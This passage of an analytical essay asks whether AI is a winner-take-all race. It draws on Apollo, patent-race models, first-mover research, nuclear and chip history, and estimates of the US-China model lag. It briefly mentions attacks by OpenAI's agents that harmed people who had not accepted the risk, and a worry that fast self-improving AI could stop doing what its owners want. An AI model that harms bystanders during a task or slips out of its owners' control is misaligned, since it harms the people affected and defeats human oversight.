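Because Congress funded Apollo, it could have slowed the program by cutting one budget, and in 1963 it nearly did. The money for AI comes from many investors and customers, so a government that wanted to slow AI would have to regulate the companies or restrict their chips. Commercial funding also means that AI development has no natural stopping point. Apollo ended once it had met its objective, but a company that built the first AGI would presumably start selling it and begin work on the next version.

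The accidents differ in who bears the risk. Grissom and Komarov chose spaceflight knowing it was dangerous. In the attacks by OpenAI's agents that Amodei described, the victims had not chosen to take a risk. So a government that compares AI to Apollo may underestimate how much caution it owes to people outside the programme, including people in other countries.

### The best case for the comparison

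The most persuasive reason to compare AI to the space race is that rivalry can get people to do difficult things quickly. About 400,000 people worked on the first Moon landing, according to Fox Business' *The Apollo 11 Moon landing cost billions of dollars* (2019). The Planetary Society attributes the Apollo programme's success partly to getting enough money when it needed it, and says most of NASA's later programmes, which usually lacked this, missed their original schedules.

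According to *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo* (Dreier, 2026), Apollo had cost about $290 billion in 2025 dollars by the first landing, compared with a projected $105 billion for Artemis, NASA's current effort to return to the Moon. Dreier writes that the United States funded Apollo "like a race it had to win" and Artemis "like a casual stroll turned into a jog".

Apollo needed the rivalry with the Soviet Union to secure public funding because there was no commercial market for trips to the Moon. AI companies are already spending heavily, and their spending doesn't depend on Congress fearing China. The comparison works better for the parts of AI that companies have little reason to pay for, such as basic research or safety tests whose results would help their competitors. A government could use rivalry with China to raise money for these without claiming that the first country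 to build AGI will win everything.

Von Braun advised the government to choose as few goals as possible and put the rest of the space programme on the "back burner". That makes sense when everyone knows what the goal is. But a government that aimed only at AGI might neglect the trained workers and ordinary uses of AI that Jeffrey Ding thinks matter more.

Prestige is another benefit. People abroad noticed who reached the Moon, and they would probably notice who built the first AGI. But the Moon landing was a single event that hundreds of millions of people could watch, whereas a company's claim to have built AGI might still be in dispute a year later. Competitors would also release new models during that year, making it harder for one country to keep the credit.

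The White House says it wants to win the AI race because the leader will set the world's standards. The race to the Moon is a weak precedent for this, because the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on the main rules for space in the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, two years before anyone landed there. The treaty calls the exploration and use of space "the province of all mankind", which a country that expected to win the Moon for itself would be unlikely to write.

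Communications satellites are a better precedent. The United States led in satellite communications in 1961, and Dryden expected that lead to produce a global system. Countries using it would have had to make their own equipment compatible with it, which is much closer to what American officials hope will happen with AI.

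## When a technology contest rewards only the first

The first country to land on the Moon got nearly all of the prestige. Most technologies spread their rewards more widely, but a few have given their leaders a lasting advantage. Since the 1970s, economists have studied what causes this difference, starting with patents, where the law creates a single winner.

### Races for a patent

A patent gives an inventor the sole right to an invention for a limited time. Someone who makes the same invention a week later gets no patent and may not be allowed to use their own work. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone at the US Patent Office on the same day in 1876, and Bell got the patent.

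*Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979) models a race in which the first firm to succeed collects the whole prize. Several identical firms each choose how much to spend on research. Spending more makes an early discovery more likely but never certain. Each firm's chance of winning is its own rate of progress divided by the combined rate of all the firms.

Adding firms to this race brings the discovery sooner, even though each firm then spends less. It also creates two kinds of waste. Each firm ignores that its spending lowers the others' chances of winning, so together they spend more than would maximise their joint profit. Too many firms also enter, since a newcomer's expected profit comes partly from reducing the chances of those already racing.

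Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, likewise concluded that competition can make research "excessively fast", with too little risk-taking. By risk they meant the chance that a project would fail, not that it would hurt anyone. Neither result means racing is always wasteful. Loury's comparison leaves out any public benefit the winner can't collect, and if the prize is a vaccine, getting it a year sooner may be worth a lot of duplicated work.

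Even a patent holder may have to share the proceeds with a rival. Bell came to dominate the telephone business only after settling a patent dispute with Western Union, which received 20% of Bell's revenue for 17 years.

### A contest between two rivals

How much rivals spend depends on how much more the winner gets than the loser. The economist Gordon Tullock popularised the simple rule that each rival's chance of winning such a contest equals its share of total spending. If one rival spends 30 and the other 10, the bigger spender wins three times out of four.

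The prize is worth V. The winner gets a share s of it, which is at least half, and the loser gets the rest. Each rival is therefore sure of at least (1 − s)V. What they are competing for is the gap between winning and losing, which is sV − (1 − s)V, or (2s − 1)V. If one rival spends x and the other spends y, the first can expect on average:

(1 − s)V + (2s − 1)V × x/(x + y) − x

The first rival should keep spending until one more unit of money adds only one unit to its expected reward. Extra spending raises its chance of winning at the rate y/(x + y)², so it stops when (2s − 1)V × y/(x + y)² = 1. Because the rivals are identical, they spend the same amount, so y = x. The fraction y/(x + y)² then becomes 1/(4x), which gives x = (2s − 1)V/4.

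The table gives the results for a prize of 100. Each rival wins half the time, so its average result is 50 minus what it spends.

| Split between winner and loser | Gap between winning and losing | Each rival spends | Each rival's average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 0 | 100 | 25 | 25 |
| 80 to 20 | 60 | 15 | 35 |
| 60 to 40 | 20 | 5 | 45 |
| 50 to 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 |

Rivals use up half of the prize fighting over it when the winner takes everything, and a tenth when it is split 60–40.

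Rivals act on the split they believe in, which may be wrong. Suppose the real split is 60 to 40 but both believe that the winner takes all. Each spends 25 and is left with 25 on average, instead of the 45 each would keep if both knew the real split. If only one of them is mistaken, it still spends 25. A rival that knows the real split and expects this does best to spend nothing, because each unit it spent would add less than one unit to its expected reward. The mistaken rival then wins for certain and is left with 60 − 25 = 35, while the loser has 40.

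The model leaves out a lot. It fixes the size of the prize, although spending on research can create more to share. It assumes that the rivals have equal abilities and that each chooses its spending once, without seeing the other's choice. It has no accidents, so it can't show how much safety a rival would give up for speed. It also counts only money. A government that hates coming second may see a much larger gap between first and second place than the split of the prize suggests, and would therefore spend more.

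### When a small head start is enough

In Loury's model no firm is ever ahead, because past research doesn't improve a firm's chances today. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) instead assumes that firms build up experience that improves their chances. It also assumes that a firm researching alone could expect a profit, but that two firms would both expect losses if they kept going until one made the discovery.

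Under these assumptions, a head start of a single day can settle the race. If both firms kept competing, the leader would be the first to gain enough experience to make competing worthwhile. It would then be certain to stay, and the follower, still expecting a loss, would quit. Both firms can foresee this, so the follower never starts, even though discovery is partly luck and it would have had nearly the same chance of winning.

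The follower has more reason to stay in the race if it can overtake the leader. If research has two stages, for example, a firm that is behind in the first might still finish that stage sooner and become the favourite. A follower can also catch up if the leader learns of its progress only after a delay. In these races, firms compete hard while they are close, and once one is far enough ahead, the others drop out.

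A winner-take-all prize therefore doesn't always produce a frantic race, because the weaker side may decide not to compete. This applies better to companies than to countries. A firm that expects to lose can invest in something else, but a government that fears for its security may keep competing at a loss for decades.

### What makes first place decisive

The winner takes nearly everything only if the loser can't get much from its own version, now or later. Lieberman and Montgomery (2012), in *First-mover/pioneer strategies*, argue that being first brings no automatic advantage and that anyone who claims one should be able to name its source. The sources they list are technology that others can't copy, scarce resources the first firm can seize, the expense and effort of switching for customers, and network effects, which make a product more valuable as more people use it.

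**The leader can exclude its rivals.** A patent excludes them by law. A company can also buy up the best sites or raw materials, and a government can use export controls or force. But keeping rivals away from a new technology achieves little if the old one is nearly as good. *Patent Races and Market Structure*, an Oxford thesis, distinguishes between innovations that leave the loser with part of the market and "drastic" ones that push it out of the market entirely.

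**An early lead helps the leader stay ahead.** Samsung's early lead in memory chips brought high profits at the start of each new generation, while it had little competition. It spent those profits on reaching the next generation first. AI that improves itself would be an extreme case of this.

**Users are locked in.** Customers may have trained their staff on a product, written software for it or signed a long contract. They may also want the product everyone else has, which creates network effects. However, *First In, First Out* (Srinivasan, Lilien and Rangaswamy, 2004) found that across 45 office products and consumer durables, pioneers survived for less time on average when network effects were stronger. This could reverse for more radical or technologically intensive products.

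Network effects protect the firm that sets the standard, but colour television suggests that the first firm may not get to set it if customers are still attached to the previous standard. The first CBS colour system didn't work with the black-and-white sets people already owned, and it failed. Colour took off once RCA introduced a compatible system.

**Others can't copy the know-how.** Patents prevent copying less often than one might expect. Lieberman and Montgomery cite Edwin Mansfield's 1981 finding that imitators could duplicate a patented innovation for about 65% of the pioneer's cost. They duplicated 60% of such innovations within four years.

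### What helps followers

If a pioneer spends $100 million on a product and an imitator spends $65 million, the imitator can charge less and make the same profit. Imitators have also become quicker. According to a study that Lieberman and Montgomery cite, competitors took an average of nearly 33 years to enter the market for a major new product at the start of the 20th century, but 3.4 years for products introduced between 1967 and 1986.

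Followers can also build with newer and cheaper equipment, an advantage marketing scholars call "vintage effects". *Deconstructing the Pioneer's Advantage* reports that pioneers have smaller market shares and fail more often where these effects are strong. Pioneers also do worse where customers mainly want quality than where they want variety. When everybody wants the same thing, such as a faster machine, whoever makes the fastest one can take customers from everyone else.

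Competitors can also learn from a pioneer's mistakes. The pioneer has to find out what customers want and teach them why they should want it, while a follower can wait until the best design is clear. In *Late Mover Advantage*, Shankar, Carpenter and Krishnamurthi (1998) recount how Maxwell House introduced the first freeze-dried coffee, Maxim, but Nestlé positioned its own brand, Taster's Choice, better and overtook it.

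### How often pioneers fail

Until the 1990s, most studies found that pioneers did very well. In a large business database called PIMS, pioneers had an average market share of about 29%, and almost half were market leaders. But the database included only surviving companies and relied on them to say whether they had been pioneers, and more than half said they had.

*Pioneer Advantage* (Golder and Tellis, 1993) draws on books and magazines, many written while the markets were young. A 1960s magazine called Howard Johnson's the "most fabulous success story in restaurant chains", a description most readers today would probably guess referred to McDonald's.

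Golder and Tellis calculated results for 36 kinds of product, from chewing gum to video recorders. They defined the pioneer as the first firm to sell the product, and failure as the end of sales under the original brand name. 47% of pioneers had failed. The average pioneer's market share was 10%, counting failures as zero, and only 11% still led their markets. Pioneers failed more often in durable goods (67%) than in other goods (28%), probably because the technology changed faster. Golder and Tellis had deliberately included famous pioneers and long-standing market leaders, so the sample wasn't biased against pioneers.

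The firms that led when sales began to grow quickly had done much better. They had entered 13 years after the pioneer on average, only 8% had failed, and 53% still led. For instance, Chux began selling disposable nappies in 1950, but Pampers, which arrived in 1961, came to lead the market.

This comparison doesn't show that entering late is safer. Golder and Tellis chose the pioneers because they were first, whatever happened to them afterwards, but chose the early leaders because they had already succeeded. The comparison therefore excludes firms that entered at the same time as Pampers and quickly collapsed. Golder and Tellis criticised earlier studies for the same kind of bias towards survivors.

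The failure rate also depends on what counts as a new market. Golder and Tellis treated 3M as the pioneer in copying machines because it was selling them nine years before Xerox. Lieberman and Montgomery object that Xerox pioneered copying on plain paper, which they consider a different market. Golder and Tellis anticipated this kind of objection, arguing that if the categories are narrow enough, every leader is the pioneer of something, and the theory that pioneers do well can never be wrong. An AI company could likewise find some test on which it came first.

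A critic quoted in the Los Angeles Times (1996) thought 47% was too high a failure rate for pioneers because many start-ups disappear by selling themselves at a profit. Golder and Tellis had acknowledged that they studied market share rather than profit, and that a failed pioneer might have earned a good return. The evidence on profit is mixed. One study cited by Lieberman and Montgomery found that pioneers were more profitable than followers for 12 to 14 years and less profitable afterward.

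Being first still often helps, but it seldom brings the whole market and the benefit usually fades. Money market funds are easy to imitate, yet the first fund of a given type had an average market share of 29.2%, compared with 19.2% for the second and 5.7% for the third. These studies are about firms selling goods and services, though, and weapons may be different.

### The atomic bomb and HMS Dreadnought

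The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. For those four years, the United States had a weapon that no other country could match, because the others had only ordinary bombs. The blogger Scott Alexander calls nuclear weapons a "binary technology" in Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, because there is no slightly worse version that destroys half a city.

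Alexander gives the bomb too much credit in thinking this brief dominance was enough to win the Second World War. Germany had surrendered before the first test and Japan was already losing, though the bomb may have shortened the war. Afterwards, the monopoly did not stop the Soviet Union from tightening its control of Eastern Europe or blockading West Berlin in 1948. The United States had only about ten bombs in 1946, and it wasn't willing to start another war to keep the Soviet Union from building its own.

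The American lead also met few of the conditions for a lasting one. Having the bomb did little to prevent others from getting it, and the explosions in Japan showed physicists that it could work. Spies, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, gave Moscow details of the American design, and the first Soviet bomb was largely a copy of it.

The British battleship HMS Dreadnought, which entered service in 1906, carried ten heavy guns of a single size and was faster than any other battleship. It made older battleships look obsolete, which undercut Britain's own advantage because Britain had more of them than any other country. Germany could now compete in a new class of ship in which Britain had only a tiny lead, and it had its first such ship in service within three years.

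Britain had reasons to go ahead anyway, since the United States and Japan were already planning ships with similar guns and waiting might have meant coming second. Britain then outbuilt Germany and still had the larger fleet in 1914, but it owed this much more to its money and shipyards than to its brief head start. Britain had more ships throughout, but James Lewis of CEPA points out that such counts don't show whether a country can use its weapons effectively.

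### Chip-making machines and web search

Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography uses light of a very short wavelength to print the finest patterns on computer chips. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines. Arbel and Tokson generally expect technological leads to disappear quickly, but they name EUV lithography and stealth aircraft as the strongest counterexamples, with leads that have lasted for decades. They attribute these long leads to industrial capacity, huge investment and tacit knowledge, meaning skills that people learn by doing and can't easily write down. Someone who stole the drawings for an EUV machine might therefore still be unable to build one.

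ASML was first with EUV machines, but when it started in 1984, Japanese and American companies were already selling lithography equipment. Being early with previous generations of machines hadn't reliably helped companies. Lieberman and Montgomery cite a study of several generations, which found that early entrants failed when other suppliers hadn't yet solved problems with the masks and light-sensitive coatings the machines needed.

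A company can win its whole market while its home country gains much less. ASML's position is about as close to winner-take-all as a market gets, but it hasn't made the Netherlands a great power. The chipmakers that buy ASML's machines also earn large profits from them, and the United States successfully pressed the Dutch government to keep the machines out of China.

Arbel and Tokson use stealth aircraft as an example of a lasting lead, while Alexander uses them as an example of a lead that wasn't decisive, since America's enemies just had planes that were somewhat easier to detect. Both can be right, because a lead can last a long time without giving a decisive advantage.

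The first web search engines gained no lasting advantage, but the market still produced a dominant firm. WebCrawler, Lycos and AltaVista were all running before Google started in 1998. Google overtook them by giving better results, and users could easily notice the difference and switch freely. By 2020 Google handled about 90% of searches in the United States.

Two of the conditions help explain why nobody has overtaken Google in the same way. Its lead reinforces itself because Google uses records of what people search for and click on to improve its results. Google also made itself hard to avoid by paying Apple and other companies more than $26 billion in 2021 to make it the default search engine. In 2024 a federal judge ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly.

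A dominant firm can still lose if people stop needing its product. Digital Equipment Corporation pioneered minicomputers, which were smaller than mainframes but too large for a desk, and was very successful until personal computers took away its market. AI chatbots now answer some of the questions that people used to type into Google.

### Electricity, cars and a sudden jump in AI

Most important technologies had no lasting national winner, according to Alexander. Thomas Edison got rich from electricity and Henry Ford from cars, but neither gave his country permanent control of the technology. Toyota now matters as much as Ford, and every developed country has electricity, cars and computers. Alexander argues that if AI is only as important as these, a country that falls behind can copy the technology and catch up.

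Alexander's evidence that all developed countries have electricity is weaker than it looks, because a country without it would hardly count as developed. He also claims that none of these technologies changed the overall balance of power, apart perhaps from a brief period when British code-breaking machines read German messages. Jeffrey Ding's history suggests otherwise, since he credits the wide use of computers with helping the United States stay ahead of Japan. But Ding and Alexander agree that inventing a technology first doesn't secure its benefits.

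Alexander made one exception. If AI could improve itself extremely fast once it passed some threshold, being first to that threshold would be decisive. A country six months ahead of its rival might then have fusion power and starships overnight. He doubted this would happen, because the supply of computing power often limits progress. He also thought nobody would have time to check whether an AI that changed so quickly would still do what its owners wanted.

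He therefore argues that some advocates of racing contradict themselves. They dismiss the danger of losing control because they see AI as just another technology, but insist on beating China as if it were more than that. This is a fair criticism of anyone who holds both views, but AI could also fall between an ordinary technology and an overnight transformation, for example by speeding up research over a year or two.

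### A checklist for AI

The table restates the conditions as questions about any technology, including AI. The middle columns show which answers would favour the leader and which would favour its followers.

| Question | Favours the first | Favours followers | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the leader exclude its rivals? | Yes, through law, scarce supplies or force that it is willing to use | No, or only at a price it won't pay | The United States didn't stop the Soviet bomb |
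| Does the lead feed itself? | Use or profit helps the leader to improve faster than others | Progress slows, or everyone gains from it | Search data helped Google |
| Are users locked in? | Switching is expensive, or people need what others use | Switching is cheap, or users are tied to an older standard | The first colour television system failed |
| Can others copy the know-how? | It depends on skills and factories that take years to build | They can buy, steal or work it out | EUV machines are hard to copy and the first atomic bomb was easier |
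| How useful is a slightly worse version? | Hardly at all | Nearly as useful | An ordinary bomb was no substitute for a nuclear one, but an ordinary plane could still fly missions |
| Do latecomers get better or cheaper equipment? | No, and old investments keep their value | Yes, and the leader's old investments lose value | HMS Dreadnought devalued Britain's older battleships |
| Can the leader gain something permanent before others catch up? | Yes, and it is willing to do so | No, or the gain ends with the lead | The American nuclear monopoly ended after four years |

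The answers may differ between chips, models and the services built on them. They may also differ between a company and its home country, as they do for ASML and the Netherlands.

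## How long a lead in AI lasts among firms and countries

The leading AI company changes every couple of months, but the United States has been the leading country for years, with only a small lead. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that every frontier model from 2023 to the end of 2025 came from the United States, and that the best Chinese models were seven months behind on average.

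### Measuring a lead in months

Researchers measure a lead by how long ago the leader passed a score that a follower has just reached. Epoch AI does this with its Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one number. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. The best score has risen by about 15 points a year since 2024, or 14 in a later Epoch estimate. At 15 points a year, a model that is 5 points behind the best is about four months behind.

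In April 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6. The best American model on that day, GPT-5.4 Pro, scored 157.7. The gap of 6.1 points corresponds to about five months. The release dates also show a gap of about five months, because Google had passed Kimi's score with Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025.

The two methods don't always agree so well. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model trailed the best model of any kind by an average of 8 points from January to May 2026. A gap that size should mean a lag of more than six months, but Epoch reported four. The difference seems to come mostly from how Epoch decides that a follower has caught up. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculates the index many times from random samples of the test results. It counts the open-weight model as level with an older leader if the open-weight model scores higher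 in at least 5% of the recalculations, which is generous to the follower. When Epoch instead required the open-weight model's actual score to be higher, the lag rose to six months.

Scores also shift when Epoch updates the index. DeepSeek's V3.2 was 2.2 points behind OpenAI's o3 in the late-2025 figures and 0.8 points behind in the mid-2026 figures, although neither model had changed. That 1.4-point shift is equivalent to about a month, so a reported change of a few weeks in a lead means very little.

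A lag can also shrink because the leader has sped up. Epoch AI found that the best score started rising 90% faster in April 2024. If the pace is now 15 points a year, it used to be about 8. A follower 8 points behind was then a year behind, and today it would be a little over six months behind with the same gap in score. This may explain some of China's apparent catching up since 2024. Chinese companies still get each American capability sooner, but that doesn't mean they are closer to matching what American models can do on a given day.

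News reports often give the gap as a percentage, which is harder to interpret. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) argues that leads in AI don't last, and cites figures from Stanford's annual AI Index showing that the gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. The 2026 edition of the index put the gap at 2.7% in March of that year and called it effectively closed, according to Zee News' Hindi article *AI की अगली महाशक्ति कौन?*. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a gap of around 3%, "the lowest on record". It must have used a different measure, since Stanford had already reported two lower figures.

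Kimi K2.6 scored less than 4% below GPT-5.4 Pro on Epoch's index, a gap that took American companies five months to cover. The percentage is a poor measure of the lead because it depends on where the index's scale starts. If Epoch added 1,000 to every score, the gap would still be five months but would fall to about 0.5%. The economist Brad DeLong suggests that AI is no longer a winner-take-all business if the top model's edge has really shrunk from 26% to 6% (DeLong, in *Paul Kedrosky Presents Us with the ECI*). He may be right, but those percentages can't show it, for the same reason.

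### How long companies stay in first place

OpenAI's GPT-4 led Epoch's index for about a year, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. First place changed hands 17 times between then and June 2026, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. The median stay at the top was about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 had the longest stay since GPT-4, at just over three months.

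These figures seem to count models rather than companies, so they exaggerate how often a company loses its lead. In Epoch's list of record-setting reasoning models, the first five are o1-mini, o1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o3-pro. First place changed models four times but changed companies only twice, because OpenAI made all of them except Gemini, which led for 16 days.

Even so, no company has held the lead for long. This is fairly strong evidence against the prediction in Anthropic's pitch deck that the leaders of 2025 and 2026 would pull away for good. The same few American companies have mostly traded the lead, which suggests that a company can lose first place and still have the money and staff to win it back. The evidence would be weaker if the lead had passed among a large, changing group of companies, some of which then disappeared.

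### Whether one company could take the market

One reason to expect a few companies to dominate is the cost of training. Suppose a frontier model costs $10 billion to train and serving one more customer costs very little. A company with 100 million customers needs $100 from each to recover that cost, while a company with 10 million needs $1,000. The bigger company can charge less, attract more customers and spend more on its next model. Few companies can pay for frontier training. In Harvard Gazette's *Who'll win AI race?* (2026), the economist Jason Furman says that Europe has an "OK" model that isn't in the running, and that no country apart from the United States and China has anything closer.

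This calculation no longer holds if followers can wait and copy. If the smaller company can train an equally good model six months later for $1 billion, it needs only $100 from each of its 10 million customers, the same amount per customer as the leader. The leader then has six months to earn back the other $9 billion, which it can do only if enough people will pay extra for the newest model.

Furman doubts that most users will need the best model. He compares AI to a car whose top speed rises from 300 to 500 miles an hour, which would matter to racing drivers but not to people who can manage with a much slower car. Similarly, he expects the improvement in AI to matter to people who use it for cybersecurity or advanced research, but not to everyone else. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, is less sure. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* quotes him as saying that he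 keeps expecting to want cheaper and faster models, but that "just being smarter is still the most important thing". Altman has a financial interest in this view because his company sells expensive models. But Furman may be overlooking uses for a better model that people hadn't thought of when they were content with the old one.

Network effects are weak too. You have to join Facebook if all your friends are on it, but you can use Claude while they use ChatGPT. Furman adds that switching between the two has been relatively easy so far. In an article for The New York Times, he described fierce competition, rapidly falling costs and uncertain profits, according to a summary by the Bretton Woods Committee. Arbel and Tokson cite Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein's argument that AI doesn't lend itself to natural monopoly, as well as an internal memo by a senior Google engineer titled "We Have no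 Moat, and Neither Does OpenAI". The coding company Cursor went beyond switching providers and built its own model on top of a Chinese open-weight one, which made it much cheaper than the American alternatives.

Switching could become harder, because an assistant that has spent two years learning how an office works, with access to its files and accounts, would be more trouble to replace than a chatbot in a browser. Arbel and Tokson admit that both sides have strong arguments and that nobody knows whether lasting advantages will appear.

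Investors seem to be betting that leads in AI will last. Furman thinks AI companies' valuations and spending fit a market where the winner takes most of it. If competition keeps pushing prices down, he expects a bear market and "real problems" in the credit system, though nothing like the global financial crisis. In that case customers would keep most of the benefit, which is nearly the opposite of winner-take-all.

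### How far behind is China?

The American lead was longest in the spring of 2024. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and no Chinese model beat its score on Epoch's index until May 2024, fourteen months later. The shortest lead before the end of 2025 was four months.

In April 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and judged it about eight months behind the frontier. DeepSeek had described the model as roughly on par with GPT-5.4, which was then a month or two old. CAISI put it closer to GPT-5, especially in abstract reasoning, cybersecurity and software development, though in maths the model nearly matched the best American ones.

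Neither DeepSeek nor CAISI is neutral. DeepSeek was promoting its own model, and The Decoder says CAISI, as a government agency, probably has a political agenda. CAISI's tests were at least partly private, which makes them harder to prepare for. But its claim that the gap was widening is less certain, because the independent firm Artificial Analysis found a roughly constant gap over the same period.

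In July, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Zhipu and DeepSeek V4 Pro, matched closed models released four to seven months earlier on cyber tasks. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025, so the middle of the range fell from eight months to five and a half. An executive quoted in NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* concluded that "what took 10 months now takes four" and that soon there would be no gap, but he compared the top of the old range with the bottom of the new one.

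That same month Moonshot released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI at front-end coding, or building the parts of a website that users see. The result came from Arena, a company that ranks models largely by asking people which of two answers they prefer. UK AISI and CAISI then tested Kimi K3's ability to attack computer systems. Their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it performed "significantly below" the newest frontier models. Both results can be correct, because a model can produce web pages that people like and still be poor at turning a software flaw into a working attack. The cyber test is more relevant to a claim about military advantage.

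In October, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's former national security adviser, put the American lead in AI at about six months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). The Council on Foreign Relations reports that David Sacks once told an audience that China was "maybe" three to six months behind, though he has elsewhere said six to nine months.

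By late November the American lead seemed to be growing. On Artificial Analysis's index, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. The Tom's Hardware article *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested that the lead could reach nine months, though that figure is partly a forecast of what would happen if Chinese developers could no longer copy American models so easily. The article also cites Epoch's estimate that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, which was no longer Anthropic's best model.

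| Source | Date | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023 to end of 2025 | Best Chinese and American models | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | Best open-weight model and the frontier | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test |
| UK AISI, in NDTV | July 2026 | Two Chinese open-weight models and closed models, on cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
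| Jake Sullivan, in The Harvard Crimson | October 2026 | The two countries' frontier models (his judgement) | About 6 months |
| Tom's Hardware | November 2026 | Chinese and Western models (partly a forecast) | Up to 9 months |

Epoch's open-weight figures are a reasonable guide to Chinese AI because nearly all the leading Chinese models have been open-weight. But the match isn't exact, since some open-weight models are American and Alibaba keeps some of its best models closed.

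China's position also doesn't depend on a single company. In November 2025, CAISI judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model yet. By April 2026 it said the same of DeepSeek V4 Pro, and in July Moonshot was in the news again. Stanford counted 35 notable Chinese models in 2025, compared with 59 American ones. If one of these Chinese companies failed, another would probably have models nearly as capable.

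### How followers catch up

Followers can read about some discoveries, as OpenAI did with Google's transformer design. Researchers also take knowledge with them when they change employers, including unwritten knowledge such as which experiments failed.

Open-weight models let a follower start from a model that another developer has already trained. DeepSeek used Meta's open-weight Llama models to build smaller versions of R1, its first well-known reasoning model. Meta then reportedly set up "war rooms" of engineers to work out how DeepSeek had made R1, according to Arbel and Tokson. Knowledge therefore moves in both directions, and Furman expects American companies to keep learning from Chinese ones.

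Distillation works even when the leader keeps its model closed, since a follower needs only the model's answers to a large number of questions. Training on those answers is much cheaper than discovering how to produce them. Anthropic says that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, distilled its models through more than 16 million exchanges, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, also accused Moonshot of distilling from Anthropic in 2026.

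Several leading Chinese developers deny that distillation explains their progress, and Anthropic, as a competitor, has an interest in saying that it does. Arbel and Tokson offer some independent evidence, noting that DeepSeek's V3 model repeatedly called itself ChatGPT and reproduced GPT-4's jokes. This is suggestive, but ChatGPT's answers are widely posted online, so a developer training on web pages would pick some up by accident.

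Distillation is better for catching up than for overtaking. A model that learns only from another model's answers has little left to learn once it can give the same answers. If Chinese companies depend on distillation heavily, they may stay a few months behind while they can keep copying and fall further behind if they can't. Anthropic described stronger defences against distillation in October 2026. American companies also increasingly hide their models' chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer, because a follower can learn more from the reasoning than from the answer alone.

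Theft could be faster than any of these. Someone who stole a model's parameters would have a working copy that day, without paying to train it. Arbel and Tokson report at least one known breach of a major AI company's systems, in which the intruder took proprietary data. They think others may have gone unnoticed. They consider AI models easier to steal than nuclear secrets, because companies keep them in networked data centres rather than in classified government buildings.

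A follower can also learn by seeing that something works. Researchers had long speculated that a model would do better with more time to reason, but nobody knew whether this would work on a large scale until OpenAI released the first versions of o1 in September 2024. DeepSeek's R1 followed four months later.

On Epoch's index, R1 scored about 139, above o1-mini from September (137) but below the full o1 that OpenAI had released in December (143). DeepSeek had caught up with part of what OpenAI announced in the autumn, but OpenAI had since released a stronger model. Arbel and Tokson also argue that o1 shifted the contest away from sheer computing power, which Chinese companies couldn't match, and towards clever methods, where they could compete. If they are right, OpenAI's breakthrough made it easier for Chinese companies to reduce the American lead.

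### What chips can and can't explain

Computing power is much harder to copy than a method. Developers need advanced chips to run experiments, train models and serve customers. Huawei's planned Ascend 950DT chip has half the memory of Nvidia's Rubin R200 and moves data in and out of that memory at about a fifth of the speed. According to figures in Tom's Hardware, the Nvidia chip can do at least 17 times as many calculations per second. China could make up for this by using many more chips, but it would have to manufacture them and find the electricity to run them.

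A shortage of chips has not kept Chinese companies from following closely. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10²⁴ calculations, about a quarter of what OpenAI used for GPT-4 in 2023, yet Kimi K2.5 scored 22 points higher. Epoch's estimate for GPT-5, which it calls speculative, is 11 times as many calculations as for Kimi K2.5. Kimi K2.5 came within 2 points of GPT-5's score less than six months later. None of these estimates includes failed experiments, and the company that goes first probably needs more of those.

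These numbers show the savings possible with better methods, but American companies can use those methods too, and they have more chips to use them on. That may be why Chinese companies keep following closely behind the leaders without passing them.

America's lead over China was fourteen months in the spring of 2024 and has usually been shorter since, though it should have grown if the American chip controls of October 2022 had worked quickly. The controls may still have helped, because the gap might have closed completely without them. Chinese companies had also found ways to get computing power, including renting it from data centres elsewhere in Asia. American policy has been inconsistent too, with the government deciding to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chips.

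The best evidence that the controls have widened the gap comes from the autumn of 2026, after the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on renting computing power to Chinese companies. According to reports collected by Tom's Hardware, data centres in the region were left with spare capacity, and Zhipu allegedly postponed its next models because it couldn't get enough advanced chips. The spare capacity suggests that the rules stopped some Chinese companies from renting, and one would expect that to cause harm such as Zhipu's delay.

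But at about the same time, American companies defended themselves better against distillation and released much stronger models, and Artificial Analysis added tests to its index on which Chinese models did slightly worse. Any of these changes could make the gap look wider even if access to chips had stayed the same, and nobody seems to have separated their effects. Comparing companies that relied on rented Nvidia chips with companies that had moved to Huawei's might help. If only those that had rented fell behind, the new rules would be the likely cause. DeepSeek is now moving to Huawei's chips, but it is reportedly struggling with the new defences against distillation, so even this comparison would be difficult.

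### The models that outsiders can't test

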